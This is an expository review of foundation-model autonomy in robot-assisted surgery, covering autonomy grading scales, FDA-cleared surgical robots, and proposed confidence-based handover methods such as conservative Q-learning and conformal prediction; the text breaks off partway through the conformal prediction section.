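# Foundation-Model Autonomy in Robot-Assisted Surgery: Supervision, Failures and Regulation

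## Surgical robots today and what a foundation model would change

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon controls a machine that holds the instruments, which usually enter the body through a few small incisions. The best-established system is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Intuitive (2026) reported 12,094 installed da Vinci systems at the end of September 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Some operations are now usually done with a robot. About 85% of radical prostatectomies (removal of the prostate gland and seminal vesicles) in the United States use one, according to Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues (2024) in *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*.

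Nearly all of these machines move only when a surgeon moves them. Several research groups want to change that with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Such a model would receive images from the robot's cameras and an instruction in words, then move the instruments itself.

### How a teleoperated robot works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists the parts of a robotic surgical system in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. The surgeon sits at a console. A bedside cart carries three or four jointed mechanical arms, which hold the instruments and an endoscope, the camera that goes into the body. Another cart holds supporting equipment such as the light source and suction pumps. In this arrangement, called teleoperation, the surgeon sees the inside of the patient in three dimensions through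 the console and moves hand controls to direct the instrument tips.

The console is designed to make the link between the surgeon's hands and the instruments feel direct. Intuitive's *Problem Solver*, a company article about the console, describes a separate display for each eye and a delay of under 16 milliseconds between light reaching the camera and the surgeon seeing the picture. Software scales down the surgeon's movements and filters out hand tremor. The newest model also lets the surgeon feel some of the push and pull at the instrument tip, which Intuitive claims can reduce the force on tissue by up to 43%. The robot's arms lock if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer.

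A lot of software already sits between the surgeon's hand and the blade, but here it does not choose where the blade goes. The FDA says on its page that the device is "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human ...". Intuitive, the manufacturer, likewise tells patients in *About da Vinci Systems* that surgeons, not robots, perform surgery.

Bone and brain surgery have long been a partial exception. In April 1985, Yik San Kwoh and his colleagues in Long Beach, California, used an industrial robot arm to place a needle for a brain biopsy, guided by a CT scan. They did three such operations before the company that marketed the arm refused to allow more, citing safety. Today's systems include Mako for knees and hips, Mazor for the spine and ROSA for the brain. According to the review *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*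 (2026), these systems combine scans taken before the operation with navigation during it, and they can automate a limited part of the task by following a predefined path or enforcing a virtual boundary. One FDA product definition, reproduced by Innolitics, covers a robot that prepares the thigh bone for a hip implant by carrying out planned movements "under user supervision".

This works because bone stays more or less where the scan showed it. Most da Vinci surgery is on soft tissue, such as the gut, which moves after the scan. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a large open dataset of surgical video and robot motion, puts surgical robots at level 1, "robot assistance", on the usual scale of autonomy levels.

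### Three ways to make a robot move by itself

Traditionally, engineers program the controller by hand. They decide what the robot must measure, how to compute a path from those measurements, and what happens at each step. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University, roughly fits this description. In work published in 2022, it rejoined two ends of the small intestine in four live pigs, and Krieger says it did so significantly better than humans. But it needed marked tissue, a highly controlled setting and a plan fixed in advance, as The Compute Optimist's *What If Surgical Expertise Could Be Everywhere?* recounts. Krieger compares it to a car driving along a carefully mapped route. Schmidgall and colleagues make a related criticism of task-level algorithms in general, which is that the robot may be able to place a suture or suction blood,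 but a human still has to say when and where.

Another way is to train a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next, so nobody has to write down the path. For example, researchers have trained the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a network design, on about six hours of recorded suturing from a benchmark called SutureBot. The resulting policy learns only that task on that type of robot, with no earlier training on other data.

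A vision-language-action model (VLA) first learns from large amounts of images and text, then trains on movement data from many robots doing many tasks, and only then specialises. This approach has worked outside surgery. One collaboration pooled over a million recorded robot movements, and the resulting model did about 50% better than its single-robot predecessor on tasks that tested emergent skills. Models of this kind can follow commands that never appeared in their robot data, such as an order to pick up the smallest object on the table. Researchers hope that a surgical version would need less new data for each operation and cope better with differences between patients.

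In surgery, general-purpose models at first did worse than a specialized one. Nelson and colleagues recount that when researchers tested three leading general-purpose VLAs on SutureBot, the ACT policy trained from scratch on suturing alone beat all of them by a significant margin. They think the architecture is fine but that household and warehouse data are too different from surgery to help much. This explanation is testable, and it led them to build a surgical dataset.

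### One control cycle

A VLA runs in a loop. With the instruction "pick up the needle", one pass goes like this:

1. The endoscope delivers the current image, in some set-ups along with pictures from small cameras on the robot's wrists. The instruction arrives as text.
2. Software cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers, and does the same with the words. Each of these lists is a token. The model now has one long sequence of tokens, part picture and part language.
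3. A transformer, a network that relates every token in a sequence to the others, processes the whole thing. In the surgical model that Nelson and colleagues trained, a vision-language part interprets the scene and the instruction, and a component known as the action expert turns that interpretation into movement.
4. Out comes a chunk, meaning a short sequence of movements. Each one is relative: shift the instrument tip this far, rotate it this much.
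5. A final layer fitted to the particular robot adapts the output to that machine, the arms move, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

The policy π takes an observation *o*ₜ at time *t* and an instruction *ℓ*, and returns the next *k* movements: π(*o*ₜ, *ℓ*) = (*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁).

The model outputs relative movements because, with joint angles, it would have to learn the geometry of each robot separately, whereas "two millimetres to the left" means the same thing on all of them. The robot-specific layer handles the remaining differences between robots. Surgical instruments run on cables that stretch and wear, so two robots of the same make can respond differently to the same command. Nelson and colleagues therefore gave each robot configuration its own output layer, even where the platform was the same.

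Early models of this kind were also slow, running only two or three cycles a second, while the console picture refreshes 60 times a second. Schmidgall and colleagues thought surgery could tolerate this, since surgical robots move slowly, stay in one place and, unlike battery-powered robots, can be plugged into a computing cluster. Chunks also help, because the model does not have to run before every small movement. In the plain version of the scheme, however, the arms act on an outdated picture until the model runs again. The basic loop also doesn't require the model to produce a plan that a surgeon could read before the instrument moves.

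### Learning by copying

Most of these policies learn by imitation. Researchers record the camera images and the operator's movements while a person controls the robot, then adjust the policy until its movements match the recorded ones as closely as possible. This suits surgery because teleoperation produces such records as a by-product. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. That is unacceptable on patients, and simulators do not yet reproduce tearing, cutting and stretching well enough for a policy trained in one to work in real surgery.

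Training rewards the model only for matching the recording, regardless of how well the patient did. Schmidgall and colleagues concede that the quality of the demonstrations therefore limits the model's performance, which is a problem when the aim is a robot safer than the people it learned from. The Open-H documentation has a field for the demonstrator's skill level because some contributors recorded expert surgeons and others recorded machine-learning researchers.

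The scarcity of failures in the recordings may matter more. Open-H consists mostly of successful demonstrations, and Schmidgall and colleagues note that data from medical failures are especially hard to get. A policy trained only on successful operations has had little chance to learn what to do when one starts going badly. Researchers can record recoveries on purpose, and the suturing data included some, but they can only do this for mishaps they anticipate.

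The general term for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or calibrated on and the case it now faces. An unusual patient can cause it, and so can changes in hardware. While Nelson and colleagues were running their tests, instruments wore and replacement wrist cameras had slightly different optics, and the ACT policy fell below its originally reported results even though the task had not changed. A policy can also cause the shift itself. A small error puts the instrument somewhere no demonstrator ever had it, which makes the next movement a worse guess, and the errors can compound. Long sequences are hard to complete even when errors don't compound. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 succeed in only about 36% of runs.

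Schmidgall and colleagues argued in 2024 that enough data and a large enough model can overcome this brittleness, and pointed to general robotics as an example. The early SutureBot results suggest that the data have to come from surgery. Policies also have to be tested on a robot or a good stand-in for one, because Nelson and colleagues found that a policy's error on held-out recordings poorly predicts whether it completes the task.

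### Why surgery is harder than the kitchen

A surgical robot that cuts the wrong duct cannot start again with another one, as a household robot usually can after dropping a cup. An operation involves many such steps, each with little tolerance for error.

Tissue is also harder to handle than a rigid object such as a cup. It stretches, springs back slowly, tears and bleeds, and live tissue moves during the procedure. The robot sees it through an endoscope, where the lighting changes as the camera moves, wet surfaces cause reflections, and the robot's own instruments often block the view. Even a perfect image would not be enough, because the right next action often depends on what happened ten minutes earlier, the patient's history and the surgeon's preferences, none of which appear in a single frame. Nelson and colleagues say that their policy cannot detect or respond to tearing tissue, a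 failing instrument or a patient who moves.

Data are also scarce. For more than a decade, the main public benchmark for surgical manipulation held about three hours of demonstrations. Privacy rules and ethics boards slow collection, and commercial robots were not designed to let outsiders record data.

### Is autonomy worth having?

The main arguments for autonomy are that there are too few surgeons, their results vary too much, and too many people can't get surgery at all. Outcomes depend on the surgeon's experience and fatigue and on the hospital's resources, and a machine that performed the same step the same way every time might reduce this variation. Schmidgall and colleagues cite pre-clinical studies that found more consistent instrument placement. They also imagine one surgeon supervising several operations at once, which would shorten waiting lists and cut costs.

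Nelson and colleagues write that the United States will lack 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons by 2036, but one of the two sources they cite is a projection for physicians in general, and the range probably covers all doctors. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* puts the much larger worldwide gap in access to surgery at about 143.1 million operations a year. Robots may not close that gap, because hospitals that can't staff an operating theatre seem unlikely to buy them. A da Vinci costs roughly $2 million and single instruments cost $1,500 to $3,000, according to *The da Vinci Code* from AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses.

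Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous robots still need a surgeon's input and close oversight, which reduces the labour they save. If each robot needs a surgeon's full attention, no surgeon is free to do other work. Much of the economic case therefore depends on how little supervision is safe, which is not yet known.

For many procedures, the benefits of robot assistance are still uncertain, even before any autonomy is added. The hospital pays for the machine, the disposable tools and the training, while the surgeon does the same amount of work. Schmidgall and colleagues treat this as a reason for more autonomy, since a robot that took over some of the work might justify its price. They may be right, but the evidence on existing machines is weaker than their popularity suggests. The FDA has cleared them for operations that cancer patients commonly have, such as hysterectomy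 and prostatectomy, on the basis of 30-day follow-up, and says that their effect on cancer survival and recurrence has not been established. If an autonomous system only matched a teleoperated one, its effect on those outcomes would be uncertain too.

Anyone deciding whether to let a model like this move an instrument inside a patient must answer four questions. How much of the operation does the robot perform and decide, and how should one grade its autonomy? How do these systems fail, on the bench and in hospitals? What can a surgeon who is watching with hands off the controls notice and stop in time? What can a regulator verify about a policy whose behaviour nobody wrote down?

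## Autonomy levels and the robots the FDA has cleared

Most researchers grade the autonomy of surgical robots on a scale from 0 to 5, an idea that comes from self-driving cars. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), who were mostly roboticists, proposed the scale in a two-page editorial, *Medical robotics*, as "one possible framework" to start a debate. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) tightened the definitions with advice from surgeons, named the new version Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR), and used it to grade the robots that the FDA had cleared for sale.

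### The scale, level by level

The 2017 scale and LASR use nearly the same names for the levels but define some of them differently.

- Level 0, no autonomy. In the 2017 version the robot only follows the user's commands. A teleoperated robot belongs here even if it scales down the surgeon's movements, because the instrument still does what the surgeon's hand intended. In LASR, level 0 means that there is no robot at all, as in an operation with hand-held instruments.
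- Level 1, robot assistance. The surgeon controls the instruments continuously while the robot helps or restrains. The 2017 example is a virtual fixture, a boundary in software that guides the tool or keeps it out of a region. LASR also puts teleoperation and tremor filtering here.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The surgeon starts a task and the robot carries it out. In the 2017 example, the surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, the robot sews it, and the surgeon watches and steps in when necessary. LASR adds that the actions are preprogrammed and predictable, and that the surgeon supplies the information the robot needs.
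- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The robot works out how to do the task, but a human has to choose or approve the strategy first. For example, a robot might use a patient's scan to propose a plan for shaping a bone, then mill the bone once the surgeon agrees. LASR also expects it to keep monitoring the patient and update the plan.
- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under supervision, like a trainee surgeon who operates while a senior one looks on. In LASR, it picks the best plan itself, gets the surgeon's approval and adapts as it goes. It may ask for help but must be able to finish without any.
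- Level 5, full autonomy. A robotic surgeon performs the entire operation and needs no human. Yang and colleagues placed this in the realm of science fiction.

The da Vinci is therefore at level 0 on the 2017 scale and level 1 in LASR. *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (2023), which follows the 2017 scale, describes commercial surgical robots as still "solidly resting at Level-0", while Nelson and colleagues put the same machines at level 1.

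The two versions of the scale also differ, less obviously, at the higher levels. Yang and colleagues count a robot that selects a single plan and waits for the surgeon's approval as level 3, because their definition explicitly includes approval of a strategy the robot selected. In LASR, selecting the plan is what separates level 4 from level 3. The meaning of "level 3 autonomy" therefore depends on which version the grader used.

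### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

*Medical electrical equipment* (TR 60601-4-1), a 2017 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The IEC, which sets standards for electrical devices, formed a joint working group with the International Organization for Standardization that began meeting on the report in 2011. The group examined an existing definition, under which a machine has autonomy if it can do its job without human intervention, based on its current state and what it senses, and recognised that this definition might need refining.

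The IEC method determines the degree of autonomy by breaking a task into four functions. Closing a wound, for example, involves coming up with possible arrangements of stitches (generate), choosing one (select), passing the needle (execute) and watching whether the tissue holds (monitor). A human or a machine can do each of these. The report offers descriptive, binary and weighted methods for classifying a system by who or what performs each function, and works through examples that include a leg exoskeleton, a robot that reshapes bone and a defibrillator.

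Some researchers then collapse the four answers into one number. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) describes a method by the roboticist Tamás Haidegger and colleagues, who score each function from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully autonomous) and normalise the sum. With equal weights, this is an average:

*A* = (*g* + *s* + *e* + *m*) / 4

where *g*, *s*, *e* and *m* are the scores for generating, selecting, executing and monitoring. Averaging throws away most of what the method found out. A planning program that proposes operations but never touches a patient scores 0.25, and so does a robot that blindly carries out a plan drawn by someone else. They would fail in completely different ways.

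LASR uses the same four functions but allows only certain combinations of them:

| LASR level | Generate | Select | Execute | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, with the robot's help | Surgeon, with the robot's help |
| 2 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 3 | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Robot |
| 4 | Robot | Robot, with the surgeon's approval | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

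The surgeon may supervise at any level. Assigning each of the four functions to either the surgeon or the robot gives 16 possible combinations, but the table has no row for most of them. For example, no row covers a robot that decides where to cut but cannot detect when the cut is going wrong.

### Forty-nine robots

In March and December 2023, Lee and colleagues downloaded every record with a decision date since January 2015 from two FDA clearance databases, and searched a third database of device identifiers. Removing duplicates left 37,981 records, most of them for products such as gloves and wheelchairs. One researcher screened these by hand and read the remaining FDA documents alongside the manufacturers' websites. The team counted all generations of a robot as one, which left 49 robots.

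Of these, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None was higher. These are percentages of robot designs, so the da Vinci, with thousands installed, counts the same as a robot that few hospitals own. Level 1 robots are probably used in well over 86% of robot-assisted operations.

The three robots at level 3 all propose a plan for the individual patient:

- TSolution One, from Think Surgical, designs a bone-cutting plan for a knee or hip implant, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches.
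- iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, from Biobot, suggests where to take samples from a prostate. The doctor can change the plan, and the robot then positions the needle guide and the stopper that limits the needle's depth.
- ARTAS iX, from Venus Concept, harvests hair follicles for transplant, tracking each one and adjusting when the patient moves.

AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, differs from them in planning. It gets level 2 because it carries out a treatment map that the surgeon has defined, though a surgeon might think it at least as autonomous as a robot that lines up a biopsy needle.

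TSolution One's level 3 grade is less well supported than ARTAS's. LASR's level 3 also requires the robot to monitor the operation and update its strategy. The published entry for ARTAS mentions such adjustments, but the entry for TSolution One mentions only that the surgeon supervises by watching a monitor and the cutting tool. TSolution One's grade seems to be based mostly on its planning software.

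Lee and colleagues see a trend towards greater autonomy, but their table supports this only weakly. Two of the three level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011 and the third in 2015, with no new ones since. The growth is at level 2, with three devices cleared since 2017. The FDA documents mentioned machine learning for just two of the 49 robots, where it helped with jobs such as lining up the robot with the patient, moving the camera and taking measurements. Three more manufacturers, including the maker of ARTAS, advertised machine learning on their websites although the FDA summaries did not mention it. The count is therefore weak evidence of how a learned policy that moves the instruments would fare.

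It does conflict with the FDA's position that a surgeon directly controls all of these machines. According to Lee and colleagues, that position is why the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015. Seven robots on the list can carry out at least some movements without the surgeon's continuous control.

The count stops in December 2023, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 for *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) and still relied on the same count of 49 robots, three of them at level 3. They found no report of a robot using a policy trained by reinforcement learning to operate autonomously on a living person.

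The meaning of the levels changes as other papers repeat the figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* gives the same 86% and 6% but describes the level 3 systems as able to carry out tasks "such as suturing or tissue manipulation" on their own. None of the three robots sutures. A reader could easily conclude that hospitals already own robots that suture patients unaided.

### Bone, eyes and radiation

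In *Surgery 4.0*, written for a French initiative on digital surgery, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) reached a very different conclusion about how far autonomy has gone. They put laser eye surgery at level 4. Once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, the lasers cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence. They also put robotic bone milling at level 4, and find the same pattern in radiosurgery, which destroys a target in the brain with focused radiation. They put the pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name", since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician involved.

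Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot above level 3, and one of the robots they rated level 3 mills bone. In both groups' descriptions, the surgeon approves a plan and such a robot then removes the bone under supervision.

Gumbs and colleagues' levels and LASR differ in how they classify a robot. Gumbs and colleagues describe levels 2 to 4 only as increasing degrees of autonomous action under supervision, without defining the boundaries between them. In their examples, the criterion is whether the machine changes the tissue instead of the surgeon's hand, which the IEC report would call execution. Under LASR, execution by the robot is enough for level 2, and a robot reaches a higher level only by taking over the planning. TSolution One proposes a plan, so it gets level 3. A laser that runs a sequence from parameters set by the surgeon would get level 2, or level 3 if its software designed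 the treatment for the surgeon to approve.

In dentistry, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* uses the 2017 scale and rates robots that drill the jaw for an implant by themselves as level 2, because they carry out a predefined task under continuous supervision. So a robot that cuts bone to an approved plan can be rated level 2, 3 or 4, depending on who rates it.

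For radiosurgery robots, the disagreement is also about what counts as surgery. Lee and colleagues excluded all radiation robots because they need no incision, and including them might have changed the highest level they reported. *And say the AI responded?*, a fieldwork study of the CyberKnife radiosurgery robot, quotes an earlier classification in which CyberKnife was the only existing system placed just below the top level. At that level, the robot carries out a complete procedure from a plan that humans have approved, and the human can only press an emergency stop during it. CyberKnife fits this definition fairly well, and *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) says it also generates the plan. A bone-milling robot fits less well because milling is only one stage of a joint replacement.

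LASR is the better guide for bone milling, if only because it has stated boundaries that others can check. But Gumbs and colleagues are right that medicine has long accepted machines that alter tissue without a person guiding them by hand, and a scale based on planning can obscure this. Their examples are less helpful as precedents for a VLA because, as they acknowledge, the autonomy in these machines is programmed rather than learned. A surgeon can inspect a milling plan before the cutter starts, whereas a VLA generates each short series of movements during the procedure.

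### Grading a robot that clips a duct

Suppose a surgeon removing a gallbladder has exposed the cystic duct, which drains it. She tells a VLA robot to clip the duct. The robot brings up the clip applier, chooses a spot and closes the clip, while she watches and can stop it.

This looks like level 2 on the 2017 scale, since a human starts a specific task and the robot completes it. The fit isn't perfect, because in the suturing example the surgeon shows the robot where to sew, while here the robot picks the place.

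A VLA is harder to classify under LASR. At level 2, the robot's actions must be preprogrammed and predictable, and the surgeon must provide the information it needs. A VLA receives a three-word instruction and a camera image, and nobody has programmed its path in advance. Level 3 requires the robot to propose a strategy that the surgeon can choose or revise, but a VLA's basic control loop goes directly from image to movement. Level 4 also requires an approved plan and the ability to handle problems without help. Most graders would probably choose level 2 as the nearest match, even though it requires predictable behaviour, which the learned policy has yet to demonstrate.

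Adding a screen that shows the proposed clip position and waits for the surgeon's approval moves the robot towards level 3. Oddly, this ranks it above a robot that places the clip without approval, because LASR raises a robot's level for producing a plan but has no level for a narrow decision that nobody approves.

The robot's score under the IEC method depends on what counts as an option. If the options are whole tasks, such as clipping now or dissecting further, the surgeon generates and selects them, the robot executes and the surgeon monitors. With equal weights and a 0 or 1 for each function, the robot scores 0.25. If the options are possible clip positions, the same robot scores 0.75, because it generates, selects and executes while the surgeon only monitors. The finer description is more useful here because the robot chooses where to place the clip, and a clip in the wrong place could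 block the main bile duct.

*How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) deals with this by splitting the selection between the surgeon and the model. In this proposal for a surgical VLA, the surgeon makes all task-level choices and can override the model at any moment, while the model may make limited low-level choices within safety limits that humans have approved in advance. The paper grades this arrangement at levels 2 to 3. It also assumes the model can monitor the tissue, the tools and its own uncertainty, which is a demanding assumption, given that the policy Nelson and colleagues trained could not detect tearing tissue. Krieger's group claims that its gallbladder system, SRT-H, has "step-level autonomy", a term that appears in neither the 2017 scale nor LASR.

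### What one number leaves out

A robot's autonomy level does not describe the conditions in which it operated. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) therefore adds two scores, each from 1 to 5, for the complexity of the environment and of the task. A robot that moves pegs around a training board scores 1 on both. Suturing scores 4 for the task, and living tissue with all its natural motion scores 5 for the environment. Without these scores, a peg-moving robot and one that sutures inside a live animal can both be described as level 2. None of the three scores measures how well the robot performed, and Nagy and Haidegger discuss performance measures separately.

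The level can also change in the middle of an operation. LASR grades each robot by the highest level it can reach. CorPath GRX, a robot for threading instruments through blood vessels, gets level 2 for a set of automated movements, although the operator controls it with a joystick and a touch screen. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* argues for grading each phase of a procedure instead, because the level can differ between phases.

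The grade doesn't measure how much of a plan the surgeon decided. At level 3, one surgeon might redraw half of the robot's proposed plan and another might accept all of it after a glance. The robot gets the same grade in both cases, though in the second it has in effect chosen the plan.

No version of the scale measures how often a surgeon has to intervene, though this rate matters more to the supervising surgeon than the level does. A robot that needs intervention in one run out of three and a robot that needs it in one out of a thousand can both be at level 2. LASR's level 4 comes closest, since the robot must be able to finish without help, but the definition sets no success rate.

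The most worrying gap is over who must notice a problem. According to Nagy and Haidegger, the surgeon must recognise and deal with unexpected events at level 2, while from level 3 upwards the system must recognise them itself and either respond or ask the surgeon to take over. Yang and colleagues also wrote that a level 3 surgical robot can work "without close oversight". Yet TSolution One is at level 3 in LASR, even though the surgeon watches the cutter to make sure that the system is operating properly. A hospital that relied on the level could expect the robot to detect faults that the manufacturer leaves to the surgeon.

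None of these scales measures safety. Lee and colleagues graded the robots from FDA documents and product pages, without testing them. Only 19 of the 49 came with clinical testing data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the levels do not fully classify risk, because risk also depends on the procedure. For example, a da Vinci at level 1 can do more harm by cutting an artery than ARTAS, at level 3, can do by spoiling a hair graft.

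More autonomy may make a device safer, and the IEC report lists faster reactions, more consistent procedures and lower overall risk among the reasons for adding it. But the working group also warned that aviation companies often introduced automation to control risk, and it then became a major contributor to fatal accidents. The group considered higher levels of autonomy still too new for a general standard and specified that nobody should use its report as the basis for a test procedure.

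The levels are still useful as shorthand. Lee and colleagues used them to sort 49 very different machines in a way that others can dispute. A jump from level 1 to level 2 is a good reason to ask about supervision, but the level is not a substitute for the answers.

### Declaring each function separately

Several recent papers propose replacing the single grade with a fuller description. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or do; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who approves, overrides and remains accountable. Gumbs and colleagues grade autonomy generously, but they also want people to declare, evaluate, supervise and revise the autonomy of each tool in the operating theatre.

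The most specific list comes from Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons and teams share control of a robot. They want a declaration for each automated function, covering its operating domain, the conditions it requires, its uncertainty, its failure modes, the plan for handover, the rights to override it and the person accountable for supervising it. For the robot that clips the duct, the entries might look like this:

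- Operating domain: clipping the cystic duct in a planned gallbladder removal, after the surgeon has exposed and identified it.
- Required conditions: both edges of the duct in view and no active bleeding.
- Uncertainty: how the model estimates its confidence in the clip position, and the value below which it must stop.
- Failure modes: a clip on the wrong structure, a clip only partway across the duct, a dropped clip.
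- Handover: the robot holds still and signals, and the surgeon takes over within a time that the manufacturer has tested.
- Override: the surgeon at the console and the assistant at the bedside can each stop the robot.
- Supervisor: one named surgeon, who has no other task while the robot moves.

A regulator or a hospital could check most of these entries, unlike a grade of "level 2". The format also makes it harder to leave out difficult cases, which a single grade for the whole robot can't record. Marano and colleagues point out that a control arrangement that works well during calm suturing can fail when the patient bleeds or the machine develops a fault, and that the bedside team may then need to take control immediately.

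Marano and colleagues state that nobody has yet validated their wider framework. They derived it from a selective reading of the literature and did not test it in an operating theatre.

Manufacturers would also find it harder to write declarations for learned policies than for the machines on Lee's list. The maker of a milling robot can specify which bones and implants its software handles. A VLA's real operating domain is whatever sufficiently resembles its training data, and nobody can determine that by inspecting the model. A manufacturer could list every condition a surgeon can see and still miss one that matters, such as the slightly different optics of the replacement cameras in Nelson and colleagues' tests. The uncertainty entry has a similar weakness, because a stopping threshold protects the patient only if the model's confidence falls when it is about to make a mistake. The manufacturer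 would have to show that on tissue.

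## The 2024 proposal for a general surgical model that asks for help

Schmidgall and colleagues made a stopping threshold of this kind central to their 2024 proposal. They wanted one VLA that could carry out steps of many different operations on a surgeon's instruction and would hand control back whenever its confidence dropped. They called it RT-RAS, a "robot transformer" for robot-assisted surgery. They argued for the design but reported no experiments.

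Training would have two stages. In the first, the model would use captioned surgical videos, such as teaching videos for junior surgeons, to learn what organs, instruments and steps look like and what surgeons call them. In the second, it would learn to move by training on recordings that pair video with the positions and movements of the robot's arms. The split makes sense because video without robot data is much easier to find. Schmidgall and colleagues cite a single collection of 2,000 YouTube videos of open surgery, while the public robot recordings they list total 206 demonstrations by twelve people.

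During an operation, the surgeon gives a command in words and the robot carries it out as long as its confidence stays high. If its confidence is low, control switches to the surgeon. The article also describes a looser arrangement, in which the system displays its certainty and the surgeon overrides it if it stays uncertain for too long. This gives the surgeon the extra task of watching the display.

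Schmidgall and colleagues considered handover the most immediate problem. Engineers usually make a machine safe by testing it on every difficult case they can list, but an operation can produce events that nobody listed. Schmidgall and colleagues did not expect a model, especially an early prototype, to adapt to these events as well as a human surgeon can, so it would have to detect them and stop.

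### Does surgery suit such a model?

The proposal argues that general-purpose models suit surgery better than most other areas of robotics. Its reasons are that surgical robots stay in a fixed position and move slowly, and that the thousands of robotic operations performed each day could serve as training data.

A fixed base helps with computing, but the rest of the machine still varies. Besides the wear that Nelson and colleagues encountered, cable-driven instruments have hysteresis, so the same command can produce different movements depending on what the instrument did before.

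Slow movement helps less than the proposal suggests, because the tissue can move before the model looks again. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a VLA on soft artificial tissue (a phantom). The robot cut out the target region in 4 of 10 runs when it executed the longest allowed stretch of each chunk before looking again, and in 6 of 10 when it looked again after at most 15 movements. Ten runs are too few to measure the difference well, but one would expect an improvement if the cutting line shifts as the tissue stretches.

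The closed design of commercial robots has made it harder to collect the data the proposal relies on. To get around this, Su and colleagues built their own da Vinci-like robot and recorded 600 demonstrations by hand. Schmidgall and colleagues anticipated some of the difficulty. They cite a study in which only 6.8% of medical authors who had published data availability statements shared their data on request. They therefore called for universities, hospitals and companies to pool recordings, and Open-H is a step in that direction. But most of the thousands of operations performed each day still contribute no data to an open surgical model.

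### Conservative Q-learning: low values for unfamiliar actions

The proposal names two techniques for deciding when to hand over control. One is conservative Q-learning, which *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced for robots and other systems that must learn from recorded data without experimenting.

The method learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The reward might be 1 for a clip in the right place and 0 otherwise. A policy can then choose the action with the highest estimate. But recordings only contain actions that somebody took, so the network must extrapolate to all other actions, and some of its estimates are far too high. A policy that chooses the highest estimate will tend to choose these overestimated actions, and a surgical robot can't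 correct the errors by trying the actions on a patient.

Kumar and colleagues add a penalty during training. In simplified notation, the network minimises

α · ( E[*Q*(*s*, *a*) for the policy's actions] − E[*Q*(*s*, *a*) for recorded actions] ) + ½ · E[(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − target)²]

where E is an average over the recorded situations, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the target is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. The bracket lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the recordings. The last term keeps the values consistent with the recorded rewards. As the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, this term anchors the familiar actions, so the penalty mostly pushes down the unfamiliar ones.

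Suppose surgeons in the recordings always clip the cystic duct near its middle, and the network correctly values this at 0.8. The recordings contain no clips at the junction with the main bile duct, and the network wrongly values a clip there at 0.95. Without the penalty, the policy clips the junction, but if the penalty lowers that value to 0.5, the policy clips the middle of the duct, as the surgeons did.

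Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the estimated value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. But the proof covers only situations that appear in the recordings, and they acknowledge that the policy may still meet unfamiliar ones in use. So the method protects against unfamiliar movements in familiar anatomy, but gives much less protection when the movements look familiar and the patient's anatomy is unusual. Schmidgall and colleagues present it as a way to avoid situations outside the dataset. This is only partly right, because a policy that keeps to recorded actions will enter such situations less often but cannot control which patient it operates on.

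The proposal also includes showing the surgeon a certainty measure derived from the method. But a low value can mean either that the action is unfamiliar or that the situation is bad and no action is likely to go well, as when an artery is bleeding. The method also needs a reward for each recording, which ordinary teleoperation data don't include.

### Conformal prediction: a threshold from past cases

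The other technique, conformal prediction, uses a model's unreliable confidence scores to set a decision rule with a known error rate. Schmidgall and colleagues took their example from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which applied the technique to household robots. In one scenario, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth option for anything not on the list, and the model gives each option a probability. The robot then has to decide whether to act or ask for help.

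To set the rule, the researchers collect *N* calibration cases for which they know the correct option. Each case gets a score, which is high when the model gave the correct option a low probability:

score = 1 − (probability of the correct option)

They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take as the threshold *q* the score at position

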